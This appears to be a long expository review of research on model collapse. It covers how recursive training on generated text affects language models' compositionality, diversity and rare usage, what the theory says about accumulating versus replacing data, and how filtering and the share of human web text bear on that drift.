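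Language is compositional to the extent that a sentence's meaning depends in a regular way on its parts and their arrangement. Guo, Wu and Yiu measured this by comparing pairs of generated sentences. For each pair, they calculated how far apart the sentences were in meaning, using labels for who did what to whom, and counted the edits needed to turn one sentence's grammatical skeleton into the other's. "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" are close on both measures because they have the same roles and the same skeleton. The compositionality score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, so it is high if sentences with similar meanings also tend to have similar structures.

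The researchers' second test was COGS, a benchmark in which a model translates sentences into logical formulas. The model saw five worked examples before each attempt. The table gives both results for Llama, with and without a filter explained below.

| Generation | Score, no filter | COGS accuracy, no filter | Score, filtered | COGS accuracy, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 34% | 0.41 | 34% |
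| 1 | 0.43 | 36% | 0.44 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 39% | 0.49 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 35% | 0.51 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.38 | 28% | 0.50 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 21% | 0.48 | 41% |

Without a filter, both measures rose for about three generations and then fell well below their starting values. Human text scores 0.43 on the first measure, so by generation 3 the models' language was more regular than people's.

The paper's explanation comes from experiments in which people passed on small artificial languages. When people only had to learn the languages, the languages became simpler until one form covered many meanings. When people also had to communicate with them, the languages remained both simple and expressive. By this explanation, language models would first lose irregular pairings of form and meaning, which would make the rest more systematic. Later, so few patterns would remain that different meanings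 would have to share them.

A correlation like this can also rise misleadingly if both meanings and forms become less varied. The researchers therefore estimated the number of independent dimensions along which the sentences varied in meaning. That number stayed almost constant up to generation 3 (12.4 to 12.1) and then fell to 7.2, so a loss of variety doesn't seem to explain the early rise in the correlation.

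The rise could also mean that the models cleaned up messy human text. To rule this out, Guo, Wu and Yiu started another chain from an artificial corpus with completely regular grammar. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 by generation 3, then fell to 0.33. They take this as confirmation, but this rise is only a third of the rise with natural text, so cleaning up could still account for most of the original effect.

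For the filtered runs, a larger model, Llama-2-13B, scored every generated passage on whether questions could be answered from it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its content. Only the best 70% became training data. In a third condition, the researchers kept a random 70%, and the score at generation 10 was 0.33, almost the same as without a filter, so discarding text didn't help by itself. Filtering with Flan-T5-XL, from a different model family, gave 0.47, so the benefit doesn't appear to depend on the scoring model being related to the model that generated the text.

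Filtering slowed the other losses without stopping them. Llama's vocabulary still shrank by about a fifth, and the share of regular English verb forms rose to 71%.

The kind of filter appears to matter. Guo, Shang and colleagues' story experiment discarded the 20% of generated texts that a classifier rated least acceptable as English, and diversity fell faster. Such a classifier favours ordinary sentences, whereas the task-based filter favours passages from which a reader can recover information. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that this difference between the filters explains the results.

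It is also unclear whether the task-based filter supplies communication. The judge never replies to the writer, unlike a partner in the human experiments, and the filter may work mainly by removing incoherent text. Testing a filter for coherence alone would help to distinguish these possibilities.

The statistics in this preprint are unusually strong. Several results have Bayes factors over 1,000, meaning that the data are more than a thousand times as probable if the effect exists as if it doesn't. These values reflect close agreement between five runs, but the runs share a base model and automatic measures, so a flaw in either would affect all of them. According to the preprint itself, with only five runs, its 95% confidence intervals contain the true value only about 81–83% of the time.

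The paper also has inconsistencies. In the main text, syntactic constructions survive longest, but a summary table appears to show morphological ones lasting longest. The main text gives an R² of 0.94 as the match between the models and human learners, but a figure caption describes it as the fit of a line to the models' own data. These results all come from a single preprint, and an independent group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

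Even if the numbers are right, the compositionality score can't detect a shift in reference, because it compares roles and structures within the model's own text. If "teacher" and "student" swapped meanings throughout, the score would be the same. The fall in COGS accuracy is more informative about comprehension, because the model has to process sentences that someone else supplied. But it could also reflect a reduced ability to write logical formulas or to learn from five examples.

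### Repetition and common sense

Two versions of a study with Llama-2-7B show a later stage, in which models get stuck. The earlier version, *Characterizing Model Collapse in Large Language Models Using Semantic Networks* by Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, used 1,000 documents each from Wikipedia, BBC news and scientific abstracts. The model saw the first 64 tokens of a document and wrote up to 64 more, always choosing the most probable token. It then trained on the results, and the researchers repeated this ten times. Each round continued from the previous fine-tuned model, unlike in the experiments with Llama and Mistral above, so changes in the network could accumulate along with changes in the text.

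The researchers drew a semantic network for each generated text, with nouns and verbs as nodes and a line between any two that occur in the same sentence. Over ten generations, the networks had fewer nodes and lines, but a larger share of the possible lines was present.

For one prompt about a medieval church in Bulgaria, the original model wrote about an apse, a bell tower and the foot of the Balkan Mountains. By generation 5, the model was repeating "The church is a", and the word network for its text consisted of "church" and "is". The apse and the bell tower were lost, but a stray Polish fragment from the original model's text, "sierp", was still there in generation 10.

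Gambetta and colleagues describe the shrinking networks as a loss of semantic diversity. But repetition alone can shrink a network, because a text that repeats one sentence has few nouns and verbs, all closely connected. The researchers counted nodes and lines but didn't check whether the remaining words were connected to different words than before. That would have come closer to testing whether the words were used differently.

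The next-token probabilities also point to narrowing. After "Despite this development, there", the original model preferred "is" but gave other words a reasonable chance. By generation 10, "is" had almost all the probability, as with repeated sampling at low temperature. The effect was weaker when researchers tested a model on a kind of document it hadn't trained on. For example, a model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text was less likely to put over 99.9% of its probability on one token when it continued a news report. Some of the narrowing was therefore specific to the kind of text the model had trained on, rather than a general loss of language.

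The revised version, *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2024), uses less extreme sampling, four models and three runs of each configuration. It adds a comparison with models trained only on human documents. When Llama-2-7B trained on its own continuations from all three sources, the variety of words within a text fell by about 7.5% over ten rounds. Training on human documents produced no such decline.

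The models in the main condition saw the same 1,000 human openings in every round, while the comparison models received documents drawn at random from a pool of 15,000. Repeated exposure to the same openings may have contributed to the difference in results.

Gambetta and colleagues also tested common sense with HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the plausible one of four endings to a text. Llama's accuracy fell by about 23% relative to its starting value when it trained on continuations from all three sources, and by much less when it trained on human documents. This suggests that the damage can extend beyond what a model writes, because the model only chooses among endings it is given. It doesn't show that words changed their reference, since a model can also choose the wrong ending because it has come to favor certain phrases or reasons less well about everyday events.

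In the earlier version, training on scientific abstracts reduced HellaSwag accuracy the most, but in the revised version it reduced accuracy by only 1.7%, the least of the three sources. Results for a single type of text evidently depend a good deal on the set-up.

Predictable text narrowed the models' predictions more, even when people had written it. The researchers sorted 10,000 human documents and 10,000 generated ones into ten groups each by perplexity, which is lower for text that the original Llama predicts more easily, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group. The groups with the lowest perplexity produced the most concentrated predictions. Generated text still did more damage overall than human text.

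The resulting filter selects the 1,000 documents with the highest perplexity for the current model, without checking who wrote them. Training on these documents matched or slightly outperformed training on random human documents, but nearly all of them were written by humans. The experiment therefore shows that perplexity can help pick useful text from a mixture of human and generated documents, but it provides little evidence that a model could manage without human text.

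### Small experiments and large models

The small training corpus is probably the biggest obstacle to applying these results to large models. In the study by Gambetta and colleagues, one round produces at most 64,000 new tokens. A word that makes up one token in 100,000 would be missing from a corpus of that size about 53% of the time. Llama 2's pretraining corpus had about two trillion tokens, in which the same word would occur some 20 million times. Sampling error would hardly affect that word in pretraining, although it could still affect much rarer words and unusual senses.

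Most of the experiments also replace all of the previous generation's text, which web scraping does not do. Every chain described here used sampling settings that favour probable text. Guo, Wu and Yiu found that raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 left more constructions in use at generation 10 and raised their diversity from 2.61 to 3.52 bits. This was still below the 4.28 bits that the task-based filter preserved at a temperature of 0.8. For all three reasons, the experiments probably exaggerate how fast a large model would lose rare usage.

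The effect of model size is harder to assess because none of these studies compares several sizes from one family, and the largest model that trained on its own text had eight billion parameters. Gambetta and colleagues cite an experiment by Herel and Mikolov in which larger GPT-2 models collapsed faster, so greater size does not obviously protect a model.

The experiments may understate the damage in other ways. All of the chains fine-tuned models that had already learned from a huge amount of human text, and several restarted from the original model in every round. A chain that pretrained each model from scratch on generated text would not have that earlier human training to draw on. The chains also lasted ten generations at most, and many of the prompts were human-written. When Gambetta and colleagues shortened the human opening from 64 tokens to 32, so that the model wrote three quarters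 of each document instead of half, all four of their measures deteriorated faster.

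## How much human data stops the drift?

No single share of human text is enough in every case. If developers keep the original human text and add generated text to it, a model's average error can stay close to that of the first model, even when human text becomes a small part of the corpus. If they instead replace the older text with each round's output, they have to keep adding new human text. Nearly all the proofs concern error averaged over everything a model might produce, so they offer less assurance about rare words and meanings.

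### Replacing old data or keeping it

Most of the chains described so far discarded the older training text in each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with accumulation, where each new model trains on the original corpus and everything earlier models generated.

Their mathematical result is for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns its weights from T real examples, whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². It then produces new labels for the same examples, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. The error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the noise-free values. For the first model it equals σ²d/(T − d − 1), so more real examples make it smaller.

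Under replacement, each model inherits its predecessor's error and adds an independent error of the same size, so the nth model's error is n times the first model's.

Under accumulation, the new noise affects only part of the data. Suppose the first model learned the weights w₁. The second batch of labels would, by itself, lead to w₁ + e₂, where e₂ comes from the new noise. Half of the pooled data points to w₁ and half to w₁ + e₂, so the second model learns w₁ + e₂/2. In the third round, two thirds of the pool average out to the second model's weights, w₂, and one third to w₂ + e₃, which gives w₂ + e₃/3. The error from round i is always divided by i, and its square by i². As a multiple of the first model's error, the total is

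1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n².

This sum stays below 2 however many terms it has. Each term 1/i² after the first is smaller than 1/(i − 1) − 1/i, and these differences add up to less than 1. The exact limit is π²/6, or about 1.64.

The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error. In the middle column, the corpus grows as fast as it does under accumulation but consists entirely of the latest model's output.

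| Model in the chain | Old data replaced | Replaced by a growing generated corpus | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

Using more data reduces the error even if all of it is generated, but the error still grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of models in the chain. Keeping the older data is the only way to limit the error. By the tenth model, real data makes up only 10% of the accumulated pool, but much of the rest came from early models that were still close to the original. The error never falls below that of the first model, because no new information about the real distribution enters the chain.

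Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extend the ceiling from linear regression to other statistical models. *When Models Don't Collapse* proves that, under standard assumptions, maximum likelihood estimation can also avoid collapse while the real share of the data goes to zero. It shows that collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly without some of those assumptions.

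Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories. The loss on held-out stories rose under replacement for every model size, and stayed level or fell under accumulation. By the eighth round of replacement, the largest model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant". However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories corpus, so the "real" data in this experiment was also generated. The experiment shows that accumulation preserves a starting corpus, whether or not humans wrote it.

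In a model that generates faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The later faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the researchers no longer saw details such as glasses. This happened even though all the original photographs remained in the training set, and it is what losing the tail would look like in images.

When data accumulates, the tenth model has to train on ten times as much of it as the first. A developer with a fixed budget could instead train each model on a random sample of the pool. Experiments in *Collapse or Thrive* suggest that models then decline slowly, but as of early 2025 no one had proved that the decline has a limit.

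### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Several other results seem hard to reconcile with this one. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, conclude that even 1% generated data can lead to collapse. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* (ICML 2026) proves that gradually reducing the share of real data fails in the long run, although that share also falls when data accumulates. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, prove that models converge to the true distribution with any constant share of new real data. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining* (published in Physical Review Letters in 2026), find that a single outside data point per round can prevent collapse.

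These papers make different assumptions about the data and measure different things.

| Work | Older data | Real data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Kept | Original corpus only | Error has a ceiling |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Single round of training | Fixed share | Error stops falling as the corpus grows |
| *How Recursive Training Collapses* | Probably replaced | Mixed into every round | Share must not dwindle to nothing |
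| Wang and colleagues | Kept | New data every round | Error tends to zero, possibly very slowly |
| Jangjoo and colleagues | Replaced | At least one new point every round | Some variety survives |

**A fixed flaw.** Dohmatob and colleagues assume that generated data differs from real data by a fixed amount, c², the average squared gap between the labels the two sources would give the same input. They then ask what happens as the corpus grows. If a share p of the n examples is generated, the error in their simplest case is approximately

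σ²d/n + p²c².

More data reduces the first term but not the second, so the error has a floor. "Collapse" here means that this floor exists, though it may be very low. If σ² and c² are both 1 and 1% of the data is generated, the floor is 0.0001, and the first term takes about 10,000 examples per input to fall that far. With 50% generated data, the floor is 0.25, and the first term falls to that level with only four examples per input.

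The accumulation result, by contrast, assumes that errors in the generated data come from the noise in a finite sample, so they shrink when the first model trains on more real data. The right assumption for a language model depends on the source of its errors. A larger corpus reduces sampling error, but not approximation error or the effects of low-temperature sampling.

Systematic errors also weaken the case for accumulation. Suppose every model's output is shifted from that model's own distribution by the same amount b, in the same direction. By the averaging argument above, the pool then moves by b/2, b/3, b/4 and so on. The total shift is 1.9b by the tenth model and 4.2b by the hundredth, and it grows without limit. Replacement is far worse, at 9b and 99b, but keeping the original corpus only slows the drift. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not see this in their language models, where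 accumulation worked even at a temperature of 0.3, but they ran those chains for only a few rounds.

New human text would stop the drift. If people write a share α of each round's new text, the displacement settles at b × (1 − α)/α, where the pull towards human usage balances the push from the models. This holds whether older text is kept or replaced. The displacement settles at b with equal amounts of human and generated text, and at 9b with 10% human text. Real biases are unlikely to be this regular, but the calculation shows why a small share of human text can prevent runaway drift and still leave a model far from human usage.

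The ICML paper's result makes sense for chains in which each model learns mainly from the one before it. Consider a model that only estimates an average from a fixed number of examples per round, of which a share α is new human data. Each round multiplies the inherited error by (1 − α), and the expected squared error levels off at 1/(1 − (1 − α)²) times that of the first model. This ceiling is 1.3 times the first model's error for a human share of 50%, 5.3 times for 10%, and 50 times for 1%. If the share shrinks toward zero over successive rounds, the error has no ceiling.

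The timing of human data also matters. The ICML paper proves that, in a Gaussian model, a constant share of real data always works better than a decreasing one when the total amount is the same. The ceilings suggest that this is because a larger share early on can't make up for a smaller one later. Raising the human share from 10% to 15% lowers the ceiling from 5.3 to 3.6, but cutting it from 10% to 5% raises the ceiling to 10.3.

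The human share of the corpus is not enough to predict the error. The tenth model in an accumulating chain trains on a pool that is 10% human and has 1.55 times the first model's error. But the tenth model in a replacing chain with a constant 10% human share has about 4.6 times the first model's error. The accumulating chain has less error because its pool is larger and its older generated text is better.

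**Slow convergence.** Wang and colleagues combine accumulation with a steady supply of new human text, probably the closest match to web scraping. They prove that a model's distance from the human distribution shrinks at least as fast as t^(−min(p, α)), up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, where t is the number of rounds, α is the human share of each round's new data, and p describes how fast the same learner would improve on human data alone.

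Over many rounds, the error shrinks in proportion to t^(−α) because the new human data in round t is a fraction α/t of the pool and removes about that fraction of the remaining error. A learner with p = 0.5, which is typical of simple statistical estimates, converges as fast with a human share of 50% or more as with purely human data, needing four times as many rounds to halve its distance. At a human share of 10%, the guarantee requires about 1,000 times as many rounds to halve it. A model can therefore converge in theory but hardly improve within any realistic number of generations.

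Jangjoo and colleagues study exponential families, models that learn only a fixed set of averages from a dataset. A simple case is the counting model of a word with two senses, which eventually loses one of them if it trains only on its own samples. A single new human example in each round prevents this, no matter how many generated examples are added. Borkar (2025), in *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, also finds that any outside source, however minor, changes the long-run behaviour.

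But the model keeps fluctuating instead of settling at human usage. Jangjoo and colleagues derive a formula for the long-run variation in its parameters. For a word whose two senses people use equally often, the formula gives every split from 0/100 to 100/0 the same probability if each round adds one new human example. With 100 new human examples per round, each sense's share typically stays within about 3.5 percentage points of 50%. More generated text slows the fluctuations but does not make them smaller.

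King's College London's announcement of the result, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, quotes Roudi as saying that one data point keeps the models from "generating gibberish". The paper itself, however, proves that the models don't settle permanently into a state without variety. It also cautions that large neural networks have far more parameters than its theory assumes.

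A preference built into training, such as a penalty on extreme parameter values, can sometimes replace the outside data. It fails in one of the paper's examples, a model of counts that falls to zero despite the penalty. Where it works, the result depends on the built-in preference rather than on human data.

### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, examined 28 papers and identified eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern average error on real data: a catastrophic increase, any increase, or an increase without limit. A fourth is a change in how quickly error falls as data increases. The other four describe changes in the distribution of model outputs: its variance shrinks towards zero, whole types of common content disappear or blur together, rare content disappears, or models produce content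 with no counterpart in the real data.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the same error curve shows collapse. When Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on generated pictures, its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who use the word only for error that grows without limit, took the curve as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

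Whether the theorems above rule out collapse depends on which of these definitions is used. Accumulating data keeps error from growing without limit, but an error 64% above the first model's would count as collapse under a definition that forbids any increase. Strong model collapse concerns how much a model gains from more data, and a model can be good despite it. The single data point of Jangjoo and colleagues prevents a complete loss of variety, but the model can still be far wrong about how common different usages are.

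For large models pretrained on the web, Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error, because human text stays online and developers keep improving their filters. They do expect models to lose rare content and some common types of content, though they can't say how much or how fast. They think the returns from more data may change, but nobody can yet specify how. They offer no separate forecast for invented content.

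Loss of rare content matters most for human grounding, but theory covers it least. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no work that connects definitions of collapse other than average error to the choice between replacing and accumulating data. They calculate that total collapse in a simple counting model takes a number of generations proportional to the corpus size times its entropy, a measure of its variety. For web-scale data this comes to trillions of generations, but a chain loses its rare senses long before then.

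Two of these researchers, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation paper, so it isn't surprising that they consider accumulation the realistic case. They are probably right about pretraining, but their forecast doesn't cover later training stages. A developer who fine-tunes a model on its own newest answers, or trains it by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, may include no older text, which is closer to replacement than to accumulation.

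### Which human text drifts most

Human datasets also differ in how well they resist drift. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran chains of 20 generations on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. In each generation, they took a fresh copy of one of four models with one to two billion parameters and fine-tuned it on 4,000 texts sampled from a pool that started with 8,000 human texts. They then added 4,000 texts to the pool, some newly generated and the rest newly drawn from human data.

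In chains trained on a large collection of tweets, quality and variety of content barely changed when one new text in sixteen was generated. Losses grew as that share rose to one in eight and one in four, then stopped growing beyond one in two. Chains trained on one set of Reddit posts lost both quality and variety, while those trained on another set or on US senators' tweets lost little. With Wikipedia, the largest drops came at intermediate shares of generated text, so more human text did not always mean less drift. Kovač and colleagues suspect that the models' own biases interact with the human data.

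To find out what makes a dataset vulnerable, the researchers divided four of the datasets into 800 clusters of texts. They ran two chains on each cluster, one with an eighth of the data generated and the other with a quarter. They then used regression to relate six properties of the human text to the losses.

Lexical diversity, or how little the texts repeat each other's word sequences, was the most consistent predictor of larger losses. Losses were generally smaller when the human text was of higher quality, as rated by a large language model, or had more semantic diversity, which is how widely the texts vary in content. However, semantic diversity had no clear effect on the loss of variety when the researchers pooled all the datasets. Longer texts tended to lose more quality, and datasets whose content clustered around a single centre also did worse.

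The contrast between the two kinds of diversity is plausible, since a corpus that expresses similar content in many different ways has many rare wordings to lose. But the evidence consists of correlations across clusters of existing text. Kovač and colleagues didn't vary the wording while keeping the content the same, so their experiment can't establish that wording is the cause.

They also trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs together, then had them generate each kind of text separately. The analysis tested for links between properties of the human text and later losses, with 36 possible links within domains and 72 between them. Of the 21 statistically significant links, only three were between domains. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four of these, so the experiment provides no real evidence that, for example, the variety of human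 tweets affects how generated Wikipedia text degrades.

If larger models behave the same way, keeping human-written encyclopedia text in the training data would do little to protect the informal language of forums. Each kind of writing would need its own supply of human text. But the models in this experiment were small and only fine-tuned, and a model pretrained from scratch on a mixture might transfer more between domains.

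The senators' tweets show how narrowing can look like a shift when researchers track only an average. When the human tweets leaned strongly left or right, the generated ones moved towards the centre. When the human tweets leaned moderately right, the generated ones ended up leaning slightly left. The breakdown by degree of bias shows that neutral tweets gradually replaced the most partisan ones, while the share of more nuanced political tweets hardly changed.

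### The supply of human text

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) is the best recent measurement of generated text on the web. Pew ran the Open Pangram detector on about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for training. In July 2026, 10% of the sampled pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. The sample includes many pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among pages with a publication date after the release, the share was 35%, according to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*.

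The 35% figure is less certain than the 10% figure because only about 10–15% of pages carry a publication date that Pew Research Center could read, and Pew warns that these pages are not a random subset of the web. Dolezal and colleagues, whose study Pew cites, also found 35% for new material, using data from the Internet Archive.

Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text. Pew Research Center's *Signs of AI authorship are less common in .edu and .gov domains* gives a rough idea of the false alarms because it includes pages collected before ChatGPT existed. In early 2021, the detector flagged 1.1% of .com pages, 0.6% of .edu pages and 0.4% of .gov pages. By the first half of 2026, it flagged 9.4%, 1.0% and 0.8%. False alarms can explain little of the 2026 figure for .com, but perhaps half of the figures for .edu and .gov. The detector also flags some pages that people wrote and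 AI then substantially edited.

Other estimates are higher. Research by the firm Graphite suggests that AI now writes as many online articles as people do, according to The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026). TianPan.co's *Synthetic Training Data Quality Collapse* (2026) puts the share of new pages with detectable AI-generated material at 74% in early 2025, but cites no source. That figure would include pages with just one generated paragraph, so it is a poor estimate of how much text people still write.

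If 35% of new text in general were generated, people would still write about 65% of it. By Wang and colleagues' theorem, that is enough human text to keep generated text from slowing down a learner with p = 0.5. Kovač and colleagues' result on tweets is less reassuring, because generated shares of one quarter and one half both led to clear losses, and 35% lies between them. The same share would probably do less damage in a much larger pretraining corpus. Developers can also draw on archives they collected before 2022.

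All of these calculations assume that human language stays the same, but it may be changing. Pew compared today's web with a snapshot from 2023 and found that em dashes had become twice as common and Oxford commas 63% more common, as quoted in Slashdot's *One-Third of Web Pages are Now Written With AI, Says Pew Research* (2026). Words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "interplay", were more than twice as common.

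This is weak evidence that people have adopted the vocabulary of models, because the web text includes models' writing. Suppose 10% of the text is now generated, none of it was in 2023, and people write exactly as before. A word would still double in frequency if models used it 11 times as often as people do, which is quite possible for "delve". The rise in Oxford commas would require models to use them about seven times as often as people do. That seems high for such a common punctuation mark, so people may have changed their habits, or the detector may miss a lot of generated text. Recordings of unscripted speech would be a better test, since a model is unlikely to have supplied the words.

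If people do pick up the habits of models, new human text will pass those habits on to the next models. Wang and colleagues prove that when the data treated as real comes from a fixed but biased source, training converges to that source as fast as it would converge to the true distribution if the data were unbiased. A model could then write like its current users even though both had moved away from how people wrote in 2021. Comparing the model's text with new human writing would reveal little drift. An archive from before ChatGPT would reveal more, but the comparison would also count ordinary language change, such as new slang and new names for things, as drift.

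## Does selecting or rewriting generated text keep it close to human usage?

Selection and rewriting only partly keep text close to human usage. Selecting the better outputs can stop random errors from building up, but it also moves the text towards whatever the selection criteria favour, which can differ a good deal from ordinary usage. When a model rewrites human documents, most of the broad content survives, but the wording becomes the model's and some detail is lost.

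### Selection as reweighting

Suppose a model writes several candidate texts and a person picks one for the next training corpus. Texts that people like will then be more common in that corpus than in the model's output. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, assume that the person picks each candidate x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is its score. With a large number of candidates, the next model gives x the probability

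p_new(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) / A,

where A is the average of e^r over everything the current model might write. Each round multiplies the probability of a text by a factor that rises with its score, and dividing by A keeps the total at 1.

For example, people might use one phrasing 30% of the time and an alternative 70% of the time, and the factor for the first might be 1.2 times the factor for the alternative. The odds of the first phrasing start at 0.3/0.7, and each round multiplies them by 1.2. After ten rounds they are 0.3/0.7 × 1.2^10 ≈ 2.65, a share of about 73%. The table also shows a favoured phrasing that starts at 1%.

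| Round | Share, starting at 30% | Share, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% |
| 5 | 52% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 73% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 94% | 28% |
| 30 | 99% | 71% |

Selection can turn a minority usage into the normal one, because each round adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the favoured option (here ln 1.2, or 0.18), however rare that option is. Low-temperature sampling can't do this, because it multiplies the log-odds and so favours whichever option is already more common. If the two options were senses of a word instead of phrasings, selection would change what the word usually refers to.

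The effect is weaker when there are few candidates. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures per prompt. If people similarly picked one of four texts, with the same preference of 1.2 to 1, the favoured phrasing would rise from 30% to about 63% in ten rounds. With two candidates, it would reach about 51%.

A filter could in principle restore human usage by weighting each text by its human probability divided by the model's, but nobody can compute the human probability of a whole text. If a model writes a phrasing 20% of the time and people write it 30% of the time, the filter should multiply the phrasing's odds by about 1.7 once and then stop. A judge with fixed preferences keeps favouring the phrasing after the model has reached 30%.

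Ferbach and colleagues prove that if each model learns only from selected text, repeated training eventually leaves only the highest-scoring texts. Each round raises the average score by an amount that depends on how much the scores still vary, so the gains shrink as the scores become more similar. But texts that tie for the top score keep their original relative proportions. For example, if programs were selected only for whether they run, the relative frequencies of different styles of working program would stay the same. These results assume unlimited data and a model that can learn any distribution. With finite data, sampling error would still gradually distort those proportions.

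The same paper connects this loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce what people prefer and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. With many candidates, t rounds of selection have the same effect as one such training run with a penalty of weight 1/t, so more rounds allow the model to move further from its starting point.

Adding new human text in each round limits the shift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the KL divergence then stays bounded, although the loop no longer settles at the human distribution. In the 30% example, if each round discards the older text, the favoured phrasing settles at 34% when half of the new corpus is human text, 66% when a tenth is, and 96% when a hundredth is.

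Image generators show the same pattern. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Under ordinary selection, the generator produced more and more airplanes, the class with the highest preference score. Mixing in real pictures brought the class proportions closer to those of the real data, but a limited number of real pictures did not protect against deliberate manipulation of the selection.

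### How a filter stops errors from accumulating

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) use linear regression to show how a judge can keep random errors from building up along a chain. The judge has an estimate of the correct weights and accepts a generated example only if its label is close enough to what that estimate predicts. Each round pulls the model part of the way towards the judge's estimate, so old errors shrink. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model converges to that estimate.

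In regression, a model trained only on its own output still converges to the true model if the judge filtering that output has the correct weights. If the judge is slightly wrong, the model improves at first because filtering removes random error, then levels off or gets worse as it takes on the judge's bias. A stricter judge speeds up convergence but doesn't change where the model ends up. Yi and colleagues caution that natural language may have no single "true model" to converge to, but the regression result explains how a chain of models can become stable while remaining some distance from human usage.

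They also tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained a generator on 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on the 10% of its own output that another network selected as most realistic. When that network had learned from 60,000 real images, the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 did only slightly better, at 17.6, while retraining without selection severely degraded the generator. Much of the filtered generator's performance still depended on human handwriting, which influenced it through the selecting network.

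The researchers selected the best 10% of images for each digit separately. Otherwise, digits that are easy to generate would have dominated the selection. A filter that ranks all kinds of text together could similarly select too little unusual writing, because models write it less well.

In one experiment, the small model SmolLM2-135M wrote news summaries, and the 12.5% that shared the most words with human-written summaries of the same articles became the next training set. Over 15 rounds, the model's scores rose at first and then levelled off. Without the filter, they stayed around the starting value. This filter was unusually closely tied to human wording because it compared every output with a human text, which few tasks provide.

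### People, external checks and the model itself

Human judges keep out text that makes no sense to them. If a model began to use "settee" for footstools, readers who noticed would probably reject those sentences. But people choose what they like to read, which is often different from what they would write. If readers share a mild preference for cheerful summaries, these could gradually displace neutral ones. Human selection therefore tends to keep text understandable without preserving the original frequencies of words and styles.

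Riis reaches a related conclusion about longer patterns in text, using simple models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words but can look several words ahead before publishing. If the models publish whatever they generate, public text eventually contains only patterns that a model without lookahead could reproduce. If publication rewards quality, correctness or novelty, longer patterns can survive, provided the standard requires them. In a simulation with a vocabulary of five symbols, the longer patterns almost disappeared without such a standard and persisted with one. The paper gives two different values for how much persisted, 0.109 and 2.57 bits, so only the contrast between the two cases is informative.

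Selection preserves the patterns its standard favours, which needn't be typical of human writing. Riis fitted a model of three-word sequences to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and ran ten generations with a filter that favoured text the model could easily continue. The filtered text stayed within known three-word sequences for longer but became more repetitive. Riis also points out that publishing only successful work leaves out failed attempts and intermediate steps, which a later model might need in order to learn debugging or proof search.

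An external check, such as running a program or comparing an answer with a known solution, preserves correctness. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculate how reliable such a check has to be. In their theory, a model sorts examples into two classes and gets a share p of the labels wrong. The judge keeps a fraction φ of the correct labels and a fraction ψ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, the next model learns the right rule if correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering:

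(1 − p)φ > pψ, which means p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

If a model's labels are wrong almost 75% of the time, a judge that keeps 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones still leaves a correct majority. The next model can then learn the correct labels because it only has to find the majority. Matching human usage also requires learning how often people use each phrasing. If people use two phrasings in a 70/30 split, a model that always writes the first has found the majority, but the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's is infinite because the model gives the second phrasing zero probability.

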